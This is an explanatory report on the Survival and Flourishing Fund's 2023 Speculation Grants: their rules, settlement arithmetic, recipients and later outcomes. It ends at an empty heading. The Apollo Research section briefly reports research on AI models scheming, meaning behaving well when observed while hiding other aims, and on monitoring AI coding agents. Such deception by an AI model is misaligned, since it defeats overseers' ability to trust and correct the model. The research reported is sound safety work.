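# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grants of 2023

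## What is a Speculation Grant, and who decides on one?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises wealthy donors on grants to organisations that work on the long-term survival and flourishing of humanity and other sentient life. The grants have mostly gone to work on the risks of advanced AI, with biosecurity a distant second. The main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype. According to its general FAQ, SFF organises the evaluation and publishes recommendations, and other bodies send the money. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the fund's running list of its rounds, shows the totals growing from about $2 million in the first round, at the end of 2019, to about $21 million in each of the two rounds of 2023. The total for the second 2023 round includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Tallinn also funded.

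SFF calls its regular grant round the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". The *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) describes how it ran in the first half of that year. Six evaluators, called Recommenders, read the applications and each entered a marginal value function for every applicant. This is a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given the dollars already granted. A Recommender might think the first $100,000 to a small laboratory very valuable and the fourth $100,000 close to useless. Software then simulated the Recommenders taking turns to spend money, each time putting some where that Recommender's curves ranked it highest. The Recommenders looked at the result, debated the cases they had voted to discuss, and revised their curves. The donors, called Funders, entered their own curves to set how far to defer to each Recommender, and could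 adjust the final amounts.

SFF intentionally lets one enthusiast get a group funded under this system. It warns that the results do not represent the average opinion of the Recommenders.

This process currently takes six to eight months from the opening of a round to its recommendations. SFF makes Speculation Grants to get money out sooner. One person with a budget approves the grant, the applicant gets the money, and whether it was a good idea is judged afterwards, in the next round.

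### One grant, from application to payment

*SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, the fund's own description, sets out the steps as of February 2025. The applicant completes the full application for the next S-Process round, because that round will judge the grant later: "To get money faster, you have to provide more information, not less." The people with budgets, now called Speculators but known in 2023 as Speculation Grantors, can read the request and approve an amount. Each decides alone, though SFF expects them to tell the others what they decide. A decision can come within a week, but SFF promises no timetable.

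Tallinn provides the money. Most of it passes through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that pays out on the donor's advice. Grants to companies go through Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), a separate firm that works mainly for Tallinn. Charities typically receive the money about 20 business days after approval, but legal checks can add one to three months.

Then the regular round reaches its own view of the applicant. Say a Speculator has already granted $Y and the round recommends a total of $Z. SFF then recommends a further

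max(0, Z − Y)

dollars. An applicant with $50,000 in hand and a recommendation of $200,000 receives another $150,000. If the round recommends only $30,000, the applicant receives nothing more and keeps the $50,000. Either way the total is the larger of the two numbers, so a Speculation Grant can only raise what a group ends up with, for any given recommendation. SFF does point out a cost in reputation, for the group and for its backer, if the round rates the grant poorly. The same rule applied in both rounds of 2023.

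### How the bet settles

For the Speculator, the grant is a bet on the round's opinion. SFF explains the bookkeeping with an invented Speculator, Alice, who has a budget of $200,000. Alice never receives this money. Her budget is a spreadsheet entry that records how much weight SFF plans to give her suggestions.

Alice recommends a $50,000 grant to the Beta Institute, and SFF makes it. Alice's budget falls to $150,000. SFF notes that, under the max(0, Z − Y) rule, it should subtract $50,000 from whatever the next round recommends that Tallinn give to Beta. It also records an "impact future" in Alice's name, which will add to Alice's budget an amount that depends on how the S-Process later values the grant. The term comes from finance, where a future is a contract that pays out according to a later price.

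To find that valuation, SFF reruns the S-Process software in an evaluation mode, without the other Funders and without the option for Tallinn to hold money back. SFF measures every dollar against the "first dollar", the most valuable one Tallinn gives in the round, which it sets at $1. Later dollars to the same group usually do less good than earlier ones, so a grant is usually worth less than its face value. In the example, Beta's $50,000 grant is worth $33,000, or 66 cents on the dollar.

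Tallinn then picks a settlement budget, the total that SFF will add back to all the Speculators' budgets after the round. SFF divides it in proportion to the valuations:

settlement value of a grant = its value in first dollars × (settlement budget ÷ value of all the round's Speculation Grants in first dollars)

The part in brackets is the same for everybody. In the example, Tallinn chooses a settlement budget three times the total value of the grants, so the multiplier is 3. Alice's $33,000 becomes $99,000, and the new budget is $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

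With a multiplier of 3, a grant increases its backer's budget if it is worth more than about 33 cents on the dollar, and reduces it if it is worth less. The multiplier also makes each Speculator's budget depend on the others' grants. Once Tallinn has fixed the pot, a colleague's excellent grant takes a larger share and leaves less for Alice. The programme's combined budgets grow only if Tallinn puts back more than the Speculators gave away.

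Some Speculators also serve as Recommenders, so they could in principle help evaluate their own grants. Under SFF's recusal rule, the software leaves out everything a Speculator entered as a Recommender when it values that Speculator's grant. Four of the six Recommenders whom SFF named for its 2024 round (Deger Turan, Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz and Irene Solaiman) appear on its February 2025 list of Speculators, as does Steve Omohundro, a Recommender in the first round of 2023.

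SFF presents all of this as its default practice, which it may change if problems appear.

### Can a Speculator gain by backing something harmful?

SFF announced the programme on the Effective Altruism Forum on 3 December 2022, and a reader soon found a possible flaw in the arithmetic. Suppose a project would do harm on average, but has a 10% chance that the next round will rate it far above all the other Speculation Grants combined. If no grant can settle below zero, the expected harm isn't deducted from anyone's budget, and the project's backer risks only the stake for a chance at most of the pot. The bet improves if no other Speculator backs the project, because the backer then doesn't have to share the winnings. This aggravates the "unilateralist's curse", in which the most optimistic of many people decides for all of them because any one can act alone.

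The reader had also co-written *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, which makes the argument about impact markets in general. These schemes reward people after the fact for the good a project did. Backers profit when the project goes well and pay nothing when it goes badly, so they have reason to fund risky projects that a careful donor would refuse.

SFF's description caps the value of a dollar at $1 and mentions no minimum. The minimum is presumably zero, since a Recommender who dislikes a project can decline to fund it. The cap probably doesn't rule out a very large payoff, because the scale is relative. If one project is far better than the rest, its dollars count as $1 each and the other projects' dollars count as only a few cents each.

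Take a hypothetical $50,000 long shot in a round where the other Speculation Grants total $1.95 million and the settlement budget is $2 million. Nine times out of ten, the long shot settles at zero. If in the tenth case the Recommenders rate its dollars twice as highly as the others, it gets about 5% of the budget, or just under $98,000. A one-in-ten chance of that is worth less than $10,000, far less than the $50,000 staked. If they rate its dollars a hundred times as highly, it gets about 72%, or $1.44 million, and the same chance is worth about $144,000. The bet breaks even at thirteen times. So the objection is right about the formula, but it applies only when the Recommenders rate the long shot far above the other grants.

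Timing also weakens it. Buyers in an impact market look back at results, whereas SFF's Recommenders judge a grant within months, usually before the project has much to show. A Speculator who backs something reckless is therefore betting that the Recommenders will like the plan, and they can mark down a plan that looks harmful on average before anyone knows whether it got lucky. The remaining concern is that the S-Process favors projects with one strong admirer, which could help a divisive and dangerous proposal.

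SFF's other checks are all soft. Speculators gain influence but no money. Their approvals are formally suggestions that SFF need not follow. They are supposed to tell each other what they are funding, and a bad grant can embarrass them. Recommenders can publicly disown a grant in the final list, though none did in either round of 2023. Even with these checks, a Speculator whose grant does harm loses no more of their budget than the stake itself. However, SFF tells Speculators that they may spend on things the S-Process is unlikely to value, so it does not assume that they are all trying to maximise their budgets.

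### The people with the budgets

According to SFF's information page for its 2026 round, Tallinn or one of SFF's advisers chooses the Speculators, who may stay anonymous. Of the roughly 40 who held budgets in February 2025, 18 had agreed to publish their names.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was among the first Speculators, and described the job in a blog post of 20 January 2022, *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* Tallinn had invited Aaronson "along with a bunch of other nerds" and defined the task only loosely. Aaronson had $200,000 to direct to charities, ideally ones with some bearing on the survival and flourishing of civilisation, and gave readers a week to pitch charities in as little as a paragraph. If a pitch succeeded, Aaronson would commit part of the money, provided that the charity then applied formally to SFF, nothing disqualifying turned up, and no other Speculator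 funded it first. At the time, SFF required charities to be registered in the United States or Britain, with some exceptions elsewhere that were difficult to arrange.

Aaronson planned to leave AI risk to others at SFF who already covered it. He instead listed mathematics and science education for gifted children, endangered species, and neglected work on climate and pandemics. SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* lists early grants, including eight totaling $190,000 to groups in mathematics, science and computing education, such as the Eugene Math Circle and AddisCoder. SFF does not say who approved these eight, but they show how far one person's interests could move funding from SFF's usual causes. In a note on the list, SFF warned that individuals had picked the grants and that their choices might not match its own long-term vision.

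Asparouhova (2023), in *Early stage funding markets for science*, classed the programme as a "scout program", alongside the FTX Future Fund's regranting scheme and the Hypothesis Fund, which gave each of its scientist scouts $300,000. According to Asparouhova, SFF differed in using its S-Process to assess the scouts as well as the applicants.

People who know a small field well enough to spot good grants tend to work in it, and some of the named Speculators lead groups that SFF has funded. Oliver Habryka, who designed the Speculation Grants process and software with Andrew Critch, runs Lightcone Infrastructure. Lightcone received no Speculation Grant in the first round of 2023. In the second, it received $250,000 early out of a recommended $410,000 (SFF, 2023). Roman Yampolskiy runs a cybersecurity laboratory at the University of Louisville, which received $100,000 among the programme's early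 grants and, in the first round of 2023, $115,000 early out of $274,000.

Habryka and Yampolskiy are on the 2025 list of Speculators. This does not establish that either had a budget in 2023, although Habryka was clearly involved in the programme from its design onwards. There is also no evidence that either approved a grant to his own group. SFF does not publish approvers' names, and any of about 20 people could have approved the grants.

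SFF's published description of the programme has no rule on whether Speculators may make grants to their own organisations, though recusal stops them from grading grants they made. The rules for Recommenders were stricter. In SFF's second round of 2021, Recommenders declared their conflicts at the start, and nobody with a conflict could direct money to the group concerned. If Speculators had a similar rule in 2023, SFF left it out of its public account of the programme. SFF could settle the question for outsiders by publishing a short rule or a column of approvers' names.

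### The rules of 2023 and the rules since

The programme began in 2022 with about 20 Speculators and $4 million, which matches Aaronson's figure of $200,000 each. By the forum announcement that December, the same number of Speculators had about $10 million. Tallinn was then increasing the budgets to help groups that had lost funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. In February 2025, the combined budget was about $20 million.

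In 2023, applicants in a hurry could also request a Speculation Grant, but they had to do so at least a week before the round's main deadline. The *SFF-2023-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* and the *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* give the dates for the two rounds, which are shown here with those for the main round of 2026.

| | 2023, first round | 2023, second round | 2026, main round |
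|---|---|---|---|
| Last day to request a Speculation Grant for the round | 23 January | 20 June | 22 April (the application is also the request) |
| Application deadline | 30 January | 27 June | 22 April |
| Decisions on early grants | most by 7 February | most by 25 July | by 6 May, to count for the round |
| Payment of early grants | most by 14 March | most by 29 August | most within a month of approval |
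| Limit per Speculator per grant | $200,000 | none stated | none stated |
| Needed to enter the round? | no | no | yes, with rare exceptions |

The *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* already included the $200,000 limit. It applied to each approver, so several Speculators could together approve a larger sum. Expedited grants were planned to arrive further ahead of regular grants in the first round than in the second. SFF planned to finish paying the first round's regular grants by the end of May, eleven weeks after most of the early grants. In the second round, the planned gap was only about a month, from 29 August to the end of September. In either round, a lucky applicant could get an answer within a week of asking.

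In the second round of 2023, SFF took applications from companies for the first time, and SFC was expected to fund most or all of their grants. Speculators in that round could also spend their balances on applicants to Lightspeed Grants. *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* announced this arrangement.

Since then, Speculators have also come to decide, in effect, what the Recommenders spend their time on. In the first round of 2023, 19 of the 30 entries on SFF's list of recommendations had received no Speculation Grant. By 2024, an application needed one to be guaranteed entry, and SFF now says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one, which can only refer to the rounds after 2023. Recommenders must at least skim every application that a Speculator has approved. They can still add one that no Speculator has backed, but this is rare.

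The size of the grants changed along with their use. In the first round of 2023, the smallest Speculation Grant was $69,000, enough to pay somebody for a while. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists 71 recipients of Speculation Grants, 42 of which received between $10,000 and $20,000. Longview Philanthropy received $10,000 early and a recommendation of $522,000. The Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists to cover AI, received $10,000 and a recommendation of $520,000. Such small grants seem meant more to qualify applicants for the funding round than to meet an urgent need. The older use continued, however. The 42 small grants made up only about 13% of the early money in 2024, and one recipient, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, received $1.12 million.

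## Who received Speculation Grants in 2023, and how did the later rounds value them?

SFF's two announcements of 2023 mark 23 Speculation Grants with a dagger. The 11 in the first round came to $2,170,000 and the 12 in the second to $3,702,645, for a total of $5,872,645. The median grant was $175,000. The grants went to 21 organisations, because FAR AI, an AI safety research group, received two in the first round and the Topos Institute received one in each round.

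The table compares each grant with the round's later recommendation. The second-round figures cover only Tallinn's money and include the second instalment from Lightspeed Grants. The last column shows any other money the applicant was due from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the round's other Funder, or from Lightspeed's first instalment.

| Round | Recipient | Work | Speculation Grant | Later recommendation | Other money |
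|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Church Lab Meiosis Team | reproductive biology | $401,000 | $700,000 | |
| First | FAR AI, for FAR Labs | shared offices for AI safety | $380,000 | $1,063,000 | |
| First | Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | AI policy research | $315,000 | $116,000 | |
| First | PIBBSS | fellowships in AI safety | $200,000 | $460,000 | |
| First | FAR AI, general support | AI safety research | $170,000 | $2,028,000 | |
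| First | Center for Strategic and International Studies, AI Governance Project | AI policy research | $155,000 | $291,000 | |
| First | BERI-CHAI Collaboration | support for an AI safety centre at Berkeley | $150,000 | $631,000 | |
| First | AI Objectives Institute | AI and human values | $140,000 | $492,000 | |
| First | University of Louisville, Yampolskiy group | AI safety and security | $115,000 | $274,000 | |
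| First | Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies | consciousness research | $75,000 | $379,000 | |
| First | Topos Institute | applied mathematics | $69,000 | $69,000 | |
| Second | MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars) | training AI safety researchers | $885,000 | $345,818 | |
| Second | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | AI policy advocacy | $600,000 | $420,000 | |
| Second | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | British think tank on extreme risks | $577,000 | $60,000 | $769,000 FLI; $226,500 Lightspeed |
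| Second | Apollo Research | testing AI models for deception | $490,000 | $643,000 | $239,500 Lightspeed |
| Second | Orthogonal | AI alignment theory | $275,000 | $55,000 | $438,000 Lightspeed |
| Second | Wytham Abbey | conference venue near Oxford | $275,000 | $76,000 | |
| Second | Lightcone Infrastructure | online forum and offices | $250,000 | $410,000 | |
| Second | Rethink Priorities, AI Governance & Strategy team | AI policy research | $175,000 | $402,000 | |
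| Second | AI Impacts | AI forecasting | $72,000 | $179,000 | $162,000 FLI |
| Second | Topos Institute | applied mathematics | $70,000 | $4,000 | |
| Second | SLT Summit organisers | conference on the theory of machine learning | $20,000 | $20,000 | |
| Second | Oxford China Policy Lab | risks from US-China rivalry | $13,645 | $1,000 | $252,000 FLI |

The five largest grants account for half the money. Most of the rest also went to work on AI. The clearest exceptions are the Church Lab team, the consciousness institute and Wytham Abbey, which together received $751,000.

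Some of these grants must have had more than one backer. The first round's limit was $200,000 per Speculator, so GovAI and FAR Labs each needed at least two, and the Church Lab team, at $401,000, needed at least three. The second round's rules include no limit, but the budgets announced in *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* averaged about $500,000 per Speculator, so the $885,000 for MATS probably came from more than one.

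### What "2023" means here

These are the grants that SFF tied to its two 2023 rounds. SFF does not publish approval dates, and some of the grants may fall outside the calendar year. It accepted requests for fast funding all year, so a Speculator could have approved a first-round grant in late 2022. SFF also told late applicants to the second round that any Speculation Grant they received would not settle in that round, so a grant approved in the autumn of 2023 could appear in the 2024 table, which has no dates either.

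There seems to be no separate list of the 2023 Speculation Grants. For that year, SFF's index of announcements lists the two rounds but not the Speculation Grants. The undated *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* describes the programme of 2022, so adding its grants to the table would mix two years. Three of its entries, for the Foresight Institute ($80,000), the Maine School of Science and Mathematics ($30,000) and the MISE Foundation in Ghana ($10,000), exactly match recommendations from the first round of 2022. It also lists grants to the Topos Institute and the University of Louisville, but the amounts differ from those of 2023.

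SFF also revised the first-round list after publishing it. Austin (2023), in *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs*, copied the list on 30 April 2023, when it had only eight Speculation Grants, worth $1,515,000. The entry for PIBBSS was missing, and the entries for GovAI and the AI Objectives Institute had no dagger. The three additions, worth $655,000, are probably corrections, since SFF applies the dagger only to grants made before the round was complete.

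### How Lightspeed Grants fits in

The second-round table is harder to read because it combines two grant programmes. One of them, Lightspeed Grants, was a project of Oliver Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, Habryka promised a one- or two-hour application and an answer within 60 days. He announced a budget of $5 million and invited requests for $5,000 to $5 million from individuals as well as organisations.

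Habryka called it "a kind of spinoff" of SFF, meant partly to give Tallinn and other donors competing ways to distribute money. About five evaluators drew value curves much as SFF's Recommenders do, and none served in the SFF rounds before or after. The software first calculated what each evaluator would fund alone. Where several chose the same dollar of the same grant, it split the cost among them and refunded the difference. For example, if four evaluators each gave a group the same $1,000, each got $750 back. The evaluators then spent their refunds on their next choices, and the process repeated until almost nothing was left to refund.

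Applicants who could not wait 60 days could ask for a "venture grant", with an answer promised in 14 days. Speculators made these grants from their SFF balances, so they were effectively Speculation Grants. Habryka planned a separate group of venture grantors for later rounds. More than 200 applicants asked for a venture grant with the full round as a fallback, according to an email of 29 July 2023 that one of them quoted under the post. The email also said that venture granting was over and that the remaining applicants would have to wait for the full round.

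SFF's table doesn't distinguish venture grants from other awards. A venture grant to someone who had applied only to Lightspeed could be included in that person's Lightspeed total without a dagger, so the $5.87 million may understate what Speculators approved.

Lightspeed's own awards came in two instalments, or tranches. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (2023) table for the second round lists the total award with the first tranche in brackets, so the second tranche is the difference. For example, Apollo Research's entry of $277,169 ($239,500) means its second tranche was $37,669. The 95 Lightspeed awards came to about $5.67 million in the first tranche and $3.95 million in the second. Twenty-seven recipients, including MATS, received nothing in the first tranche.

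This fits Habryka's recollection in the forum thread *I’m interested to know why we haven’t seen Lightspeed Grants again?* that more money arrived after the original decisions and led Lightspeed to reverse some rejections. Habryka also said there that no second round had followed because running the program was expensive and donors were much less willing to pay for choosing grants than for the grants themselves. The first round had taken about eight months of staff time, plus $20,000 for each of five evaluators, and Lightcone would have needed something like $500,000 a year to continue.

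SFF's full list of past recommendations adds Lightspeed's second tranche to Tallinn's other recommendations for the round and leaves out the first tranche. The table above does the same. Apollo's total of $643,000 therefore includes $37,669 from Lightspeed's second tranche, $490,000 through SFF, and $115,331 through SFC, the company that pays Tallinn's grants to businesses. SFF's second-round table shows $490,000 for Apollo in both the grant and the SFF recommendation columns, and this match seems to come from how SFF divided the total among its channels.

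Four of the entries (MATS, Orthogonal, Wytham Abbey and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund) also have a paragraph sign (¶), which means that the Speculation Grant was larger than the SFF recommendation and Lightspeed's second tranche combined, and replaces both. The recipient still keeps any first-tranche money. Orthogonal was therefore due $713,000, made up of $275,000 from its Speculation Grant and $438,000 from Lightspeed's first tranche, although SFF's round had recommended nothing. Across the four groups, the Speculation Grants replaced $450,943 of Lightspeed's second tranche.

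### How the grants compare with the recommendations

In the first round, the recommendation was at least as large as the Speculation Grant in 10 of 11 cases, and usually much larger. Speculation Grants for the 11 entries totalled $2.17 million, and recommendations totalled $6.50 million. FAR AI's general application received a $170,000 Speculation Grant and a recommendation twelve times as large. GovAI was the exception, with a $315,000 grant and a $116,000 recommendation. In the second round, Tallinn's recommended amount was at least as large as the grant in 5 of 12 cases, and the recommendations totalled $2.62 million, compared with $3.70 million in grants.

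MATS had the largest gap. SFF's round recommended $48,000, and Lightspeed's second tranche added $297,818. The amount by which the Speculation Grant exceeded them was

$885,000 − $48,000 − $297,818 = $539,182.

The same subtraction gives $517,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, $220,000 for Orthogonal, $199,000 for Wytham Abbey, $180,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, $66,000 for the Topos Institute and $12,645 for the Oxford China Policy Lab. The seven amounts total $1,733,827, nearly half of the round's Speculation Grant money.

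SFF reported that $2.51 million had already been distributed beyond what the round recommended, including money from a grant Tallinn made alone. That grant gave $1 million to the physicist Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for which the round recommended $223,000. The grant also appears in a reader's list of the year's ten largest donations, posted under *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (2024). Adding the $777,000 difference to the total above gives $2,510,827, which agrees with SFF's figure.

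The agreement also suggests that the second-round list is complete, at least for grants that the round rated poorly. If SFF had left off a group that a Speculator backed and the round then recommended nothing for, the published excess should be larger than the sum of the excesses on the list. The first round has no such check. Every group on its list has a recommendation above zero, and SFF published only a rounded total, so a failed grant or two could be missing, and the record of 10 out of 11 deserves some caution.

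A group receives the larger of its Speculation Grant and its later recommendation, so a Speculation Grant below the recommendation only makes the money arrive sooner. About $3.94 million of the $5.87 million therefore arrived early but would have arrived anyway, and $1.93 million was extra. This assumes that the recommendations would have been the same without the early grants.

The two rounds' figures are not fully comparable, because the first-round announcement doesn't separate Tallinn's money from FLI's, as a commenter on Austin's post noticed in November 2023. SFF's full list credits that whole round to Tallinn, probably wrongly. It lists $3,247,000 for the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, while the list of Tallinn's largest donations shows $1,846,000, and Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants* includes support for the same team. The FLI page also lists FAR AI, the AI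 Objectives Institute and the BERI-CHAI collaboration, so FLI may account for part of their recommendations too. If both donors are counted in both rounds, recommendations exceeded the Speculation Grants in 10 of 11 cases in the first round and 7 of 12 in the second. The second-round count includes the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Oxford China Policy Lab, whose recommendations exceed their grants only when FLI's money is included.

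### Why a low recommendation need not be a poor verdict

Tallinn's column alone can wrongly suggest that the Recommenders found a Speculation Grant too large. For the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Tallinn's recommended amount was only $60,000, about a tenth of its $577,000 Speculation Grant, but FLI's was $769,000 and Lightspeed had awarded another $226,500. The think tank appears to have impressed everybody, and Tallinn had little reason to add much once other donors had covered most of what it could use well.

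Lightspeed had a similar effect on other applicants. SFF set its grant amounts after Lightspeed had set its own, to avoid overfunding groups that had applied to both, and SFF's Recommenders and Funders aimed for a total amount of funding for each applicant. Orthogonal received $493,000 from Lightspeed, much more than its Speculation Grant, and then nothing from SFF's round. This more likely means SFF thought Orthogonal had enough money than that SFF rejected it, though the figures cannot rule out that SFF's Recommenders also liked Orthogonal less than Lightspeed's evaluators did.

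SFF's second round also had less money. It recommended $9.16 million excluding Lightspeed, less than half the first round's total, and the software stops funding each group sooner when there is less to distribute. Lightcone's recommendation fell from $1,733,000 to $410,000 between the rounds, and PIBBSS's fell from $460,000 to $186,000. Some of these groups presumably needed less because they had just received a large grant. The Center for AI Safety's recommendation, however, rose from $22,000 to $893,000. Still, a Speculator who made equally good choices in both halves of the year would probably have looked worse in the second.

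Four second-round grants were larger than the total recommended for the group, even counting all the money from FLI and Lightspeed: those to MATS, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Wytham Abbey and the Topos Institute. Even for these four, the recommendation is a crude measure of the grant's value, because it shows only where funding stopped. Suppose two groups each hold a $200,000 Speculation Grant and each get a recommendation of $100,000. The first group has no use for a second $100,000. The other group could use it almost as well as its first $100,000, but isn't recommended for it because other applicants could use it slightly better. The second group's grant was clearly better, even though the recommendations are the same.

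Settlement would distinguish the two because it values every dollar of the grant, including those above the recommended amount. SFF has published the settlement formula but apparently not the values for any 2023 grant, so outsiders cannot tell which Speculators gained budget that year or whether the backers of MATS lost any.

SFF's 2024 recommendations offer some indirect evidence of how its evaluators valued these groups. They include $1,621,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, $639,000 for MATS and $213,000 for the Topos Institute, all well above their 2023 figures. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has $1,083,000 from Tallinn alone. Different Recommenders were judging a later year's plans, so the figures don't show whether the earlier grants were the right size, but they make it unlikely that SFF's evaluators thought poorly of the groups. GovAI's recommendation was just $5,000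 in the second round of 2023, and it is absent from the 2024 list, but SFF's 2026 round recommended at least $552,000 for it.

Wytham Abbey has the weakest record of the 23. SFF recommended nothing for it in its own round, Lightspeed awarded it $76,000, but only in the second tranche, and it is not among the 2024 recommendations.

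## Which recipients were new AI safety groups, and what became of them?

Four of the 21 organisations were AI safety groups that started in or around 2023: Apollo Research, Orthogonal, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and, probably, the Oxford China Policy Lab. Together they received $1,378,645, a little under a quarter of the year's Speculation Grants. Two more recipients are borderline. Rethink Priorities' AI governance team already existed and later changed its name, and some organisers of the SLT Summit founded the research group Timaeus a few months after the conference. None of the six recipients appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table for the first round of 2023.

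### Apollo Research

*Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023) introduced the group at the end of May 2023. The founders worried about AI models that behave well under observation while hiding other aims, behaviour that researchers now usually call scheming. Apollo Research planned to build behavioural tests for deception. It also planned to work on interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, because it expected sufficiently capable models to fool any test of behaviour alone. It hoped to audit models for their developers and advise governments as well.

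At its launch, Apollo had enough money to start but was $1.4 million short for its first year. In June, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,535,480 for its start-up costs (*Apollo Research*, 2023). Apollo then asked for about $600,000 more on Manifund, a website where selected donors, called regrantors, give from budgets and post their reasons. In the discussion of its application, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, Apollo said it had about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, about $500,000 in SFF "speculation grants" and less than $200,000 from everybody else. The second figure fits the $490,000 in SFF's table, and the plural "grants" suggests that more than one Speculator contributed. The Speculation Grant thus made up between a fifth and a quarter of Apollo's early money.

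SFF has not published its Speculators' reasons for backing Apollo, but the Manifund regrantors explained theirs. Evan Hubinger and Tristan Hume, who agreed to give $300,000 between them, liked the research plan and knew the founders' earlier work. Hubinger disclosed that he had mentored Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive. He worried that Apollo might hire too quickly and that a small outside laboratory might struggle to get access to the most advanced models.

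The second worry was mostly unfounded. In its first year, Apollo Research tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service before release and won a contract to develop deception tests for the UK AI Safety Institute. In 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release and published what it describes as the first evidence that frontier models can scheme when something in their instructions prompts them to. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports on a joint project with Apollo that found behaviour consistent with scheming in several developers' models in controlled tests, and tried an early method of reducing it.

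Money remained a problem for longer. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* describes a further grant of $2,178,700, but Apollo Research was still inviting donations in its *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024). It had hired five people in six months and was starting to work with Amazon and Microsoft, but its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising. The group had not found enough donors willing to commit to seven-figure sums every year (Apollo Research, 2024).

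In January 2026, Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. The founders had raised this possibility in 2023, when they were operating under the charitable status of Rethink Priorities and expected to leave within a year. They wrote that they would ideally be funded by philanthropic or public money, and that selling audits could give them bad incentives. Their decision on whether to become commercial would depend partly on how much donors gave.

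Apollo Research (2026) attributes the change to growing demand for its work and to the scale that a company can reach, and does not mention a shortage of donations. Investors led by the venture firm 50Y paid for a new product team. The company bought the non-profit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer, though the announcement doesn't give the figure. Apollo also reserved a board seat for an independent "mission director", who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who was a Recommender in SFF's first round of 2023, before Apollo applied.

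Charitable grants, including Tallinn's, therefore helped build something that investors now partly own. Donors had reason to expect this from what the founders had published, and the non-profit received the payment for the intellectual property. Apollo has said the non-profit will spend its remaining money on its original mission, but in January it had not decided how.

The company's work has moved somewhat from its 2023 plan. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes research on how scheming arises in training, a governance team, and a product called Watcher that monitors AI coding agents. It doesn't list a separate interpretability team. Apollo Research (2023) named Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey as leading or guiding the interpretability half of its agenda, and none of them is on the current staff page. Of the seven people who wrote the launch post, only Hobbhahn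 and Jérémy Scheurer are still listed. The company had seven staff in mid-2023, and the page now lists more than 35.

In September 2026, Apollo Research published an account of Hobbhahn's testimony to the US Senate about misaligned AI. In November, it described a four-month pilot in which six of its evaluators worked with OpenAI on models in training and in internal use. The pilot resembles the role the founders wanted in 2023, when they argued that outside auditors would eventually need to see more than a model's answers.

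### The Center for AI Safety Action Fund

The Action Fund was the new sister organisation of the Center for AI Safety, set up for political advocacy. The Center, which Dan Hendrycks directs, was well known by the summer of 2023 for its one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. American charities can do only limited lobbying, so many set up a separate body for it. In 2023, Tallinn's money for the Action Fund went through SFC, his channel for companies, while the grant recommended for the Center went through his charitable channel.

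The Action Fund's best-known campaign was for SB 1047, a California bill that it co-sponsored in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The $600,000 Speculation Grant came early enough that it could have paid for some of the groundwork, but SFF's table gives its purpose only as "general support".

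The Action Fund has since received more support from SFF than any other new group on the 2023 list. Speculators kept giving it early grants well beyond its start-up stage. Their grants of $600,000, $1,120,000 and $285,000 make up about two-thirds of the $2,993,000 that SFF's processes directed to it over the three years.

The Fund recommended another $1,146,000 in 2024 for the Center for AI Safety, the advocacy group's parent. In 2025 the Center received a Speculation Grant of $433,911, more than the $289,000 that the round then recommended. An advocacy group with a parent this large is much less likely to fail than a handful of researchers starting alone, so its survival is weaker evidence of a Speculator's foresight.

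### Orthogonal

Tamsin Leake announced Orthogonal in April 2023 as a non-profit for agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. Most alignment researchers try to make existing models behave better. Leake instead wanted to write down a mathematical goal that would remain safe however capable the system pursuing it became, and then have an AI pursue exactly that goal.

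Leake's main proposal was the "question-answer counterfactual interval", or QACI. Roughly, a person receives a question as a piece of data and later records an answer. The formal goal would locate those two pieces of data in a mathematical model of the world, then determine what the answer would have been if the question had been different. An AI could then take its aims from a person's considered judgement, without anyone having to define human values directly. The difficulty is writing a definition that picks out the right data in a complete description of the universe, even when a very powerful system is searching for other ways to interpret it.

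Orthogonal's research was a long shot, and Tallinn's programmes funded it generously for a new theory group, with $713,000 due from Lightspeed and the Speculation Grant together. Orthogonal does not appear in SFF's later lists, but that doesn't establish that it closed. It may not have applied, it may still have had money, or no Speculator or Recommender may have wanted to support it again. Orthogonal has nothing like Apollo's contracts or the Action Fund's bill to help an outsider judge the grant, and a theory of this kind might take many years to prove useful, if it ever did.

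### The Oxford China Policy Lab and the two borderline cases

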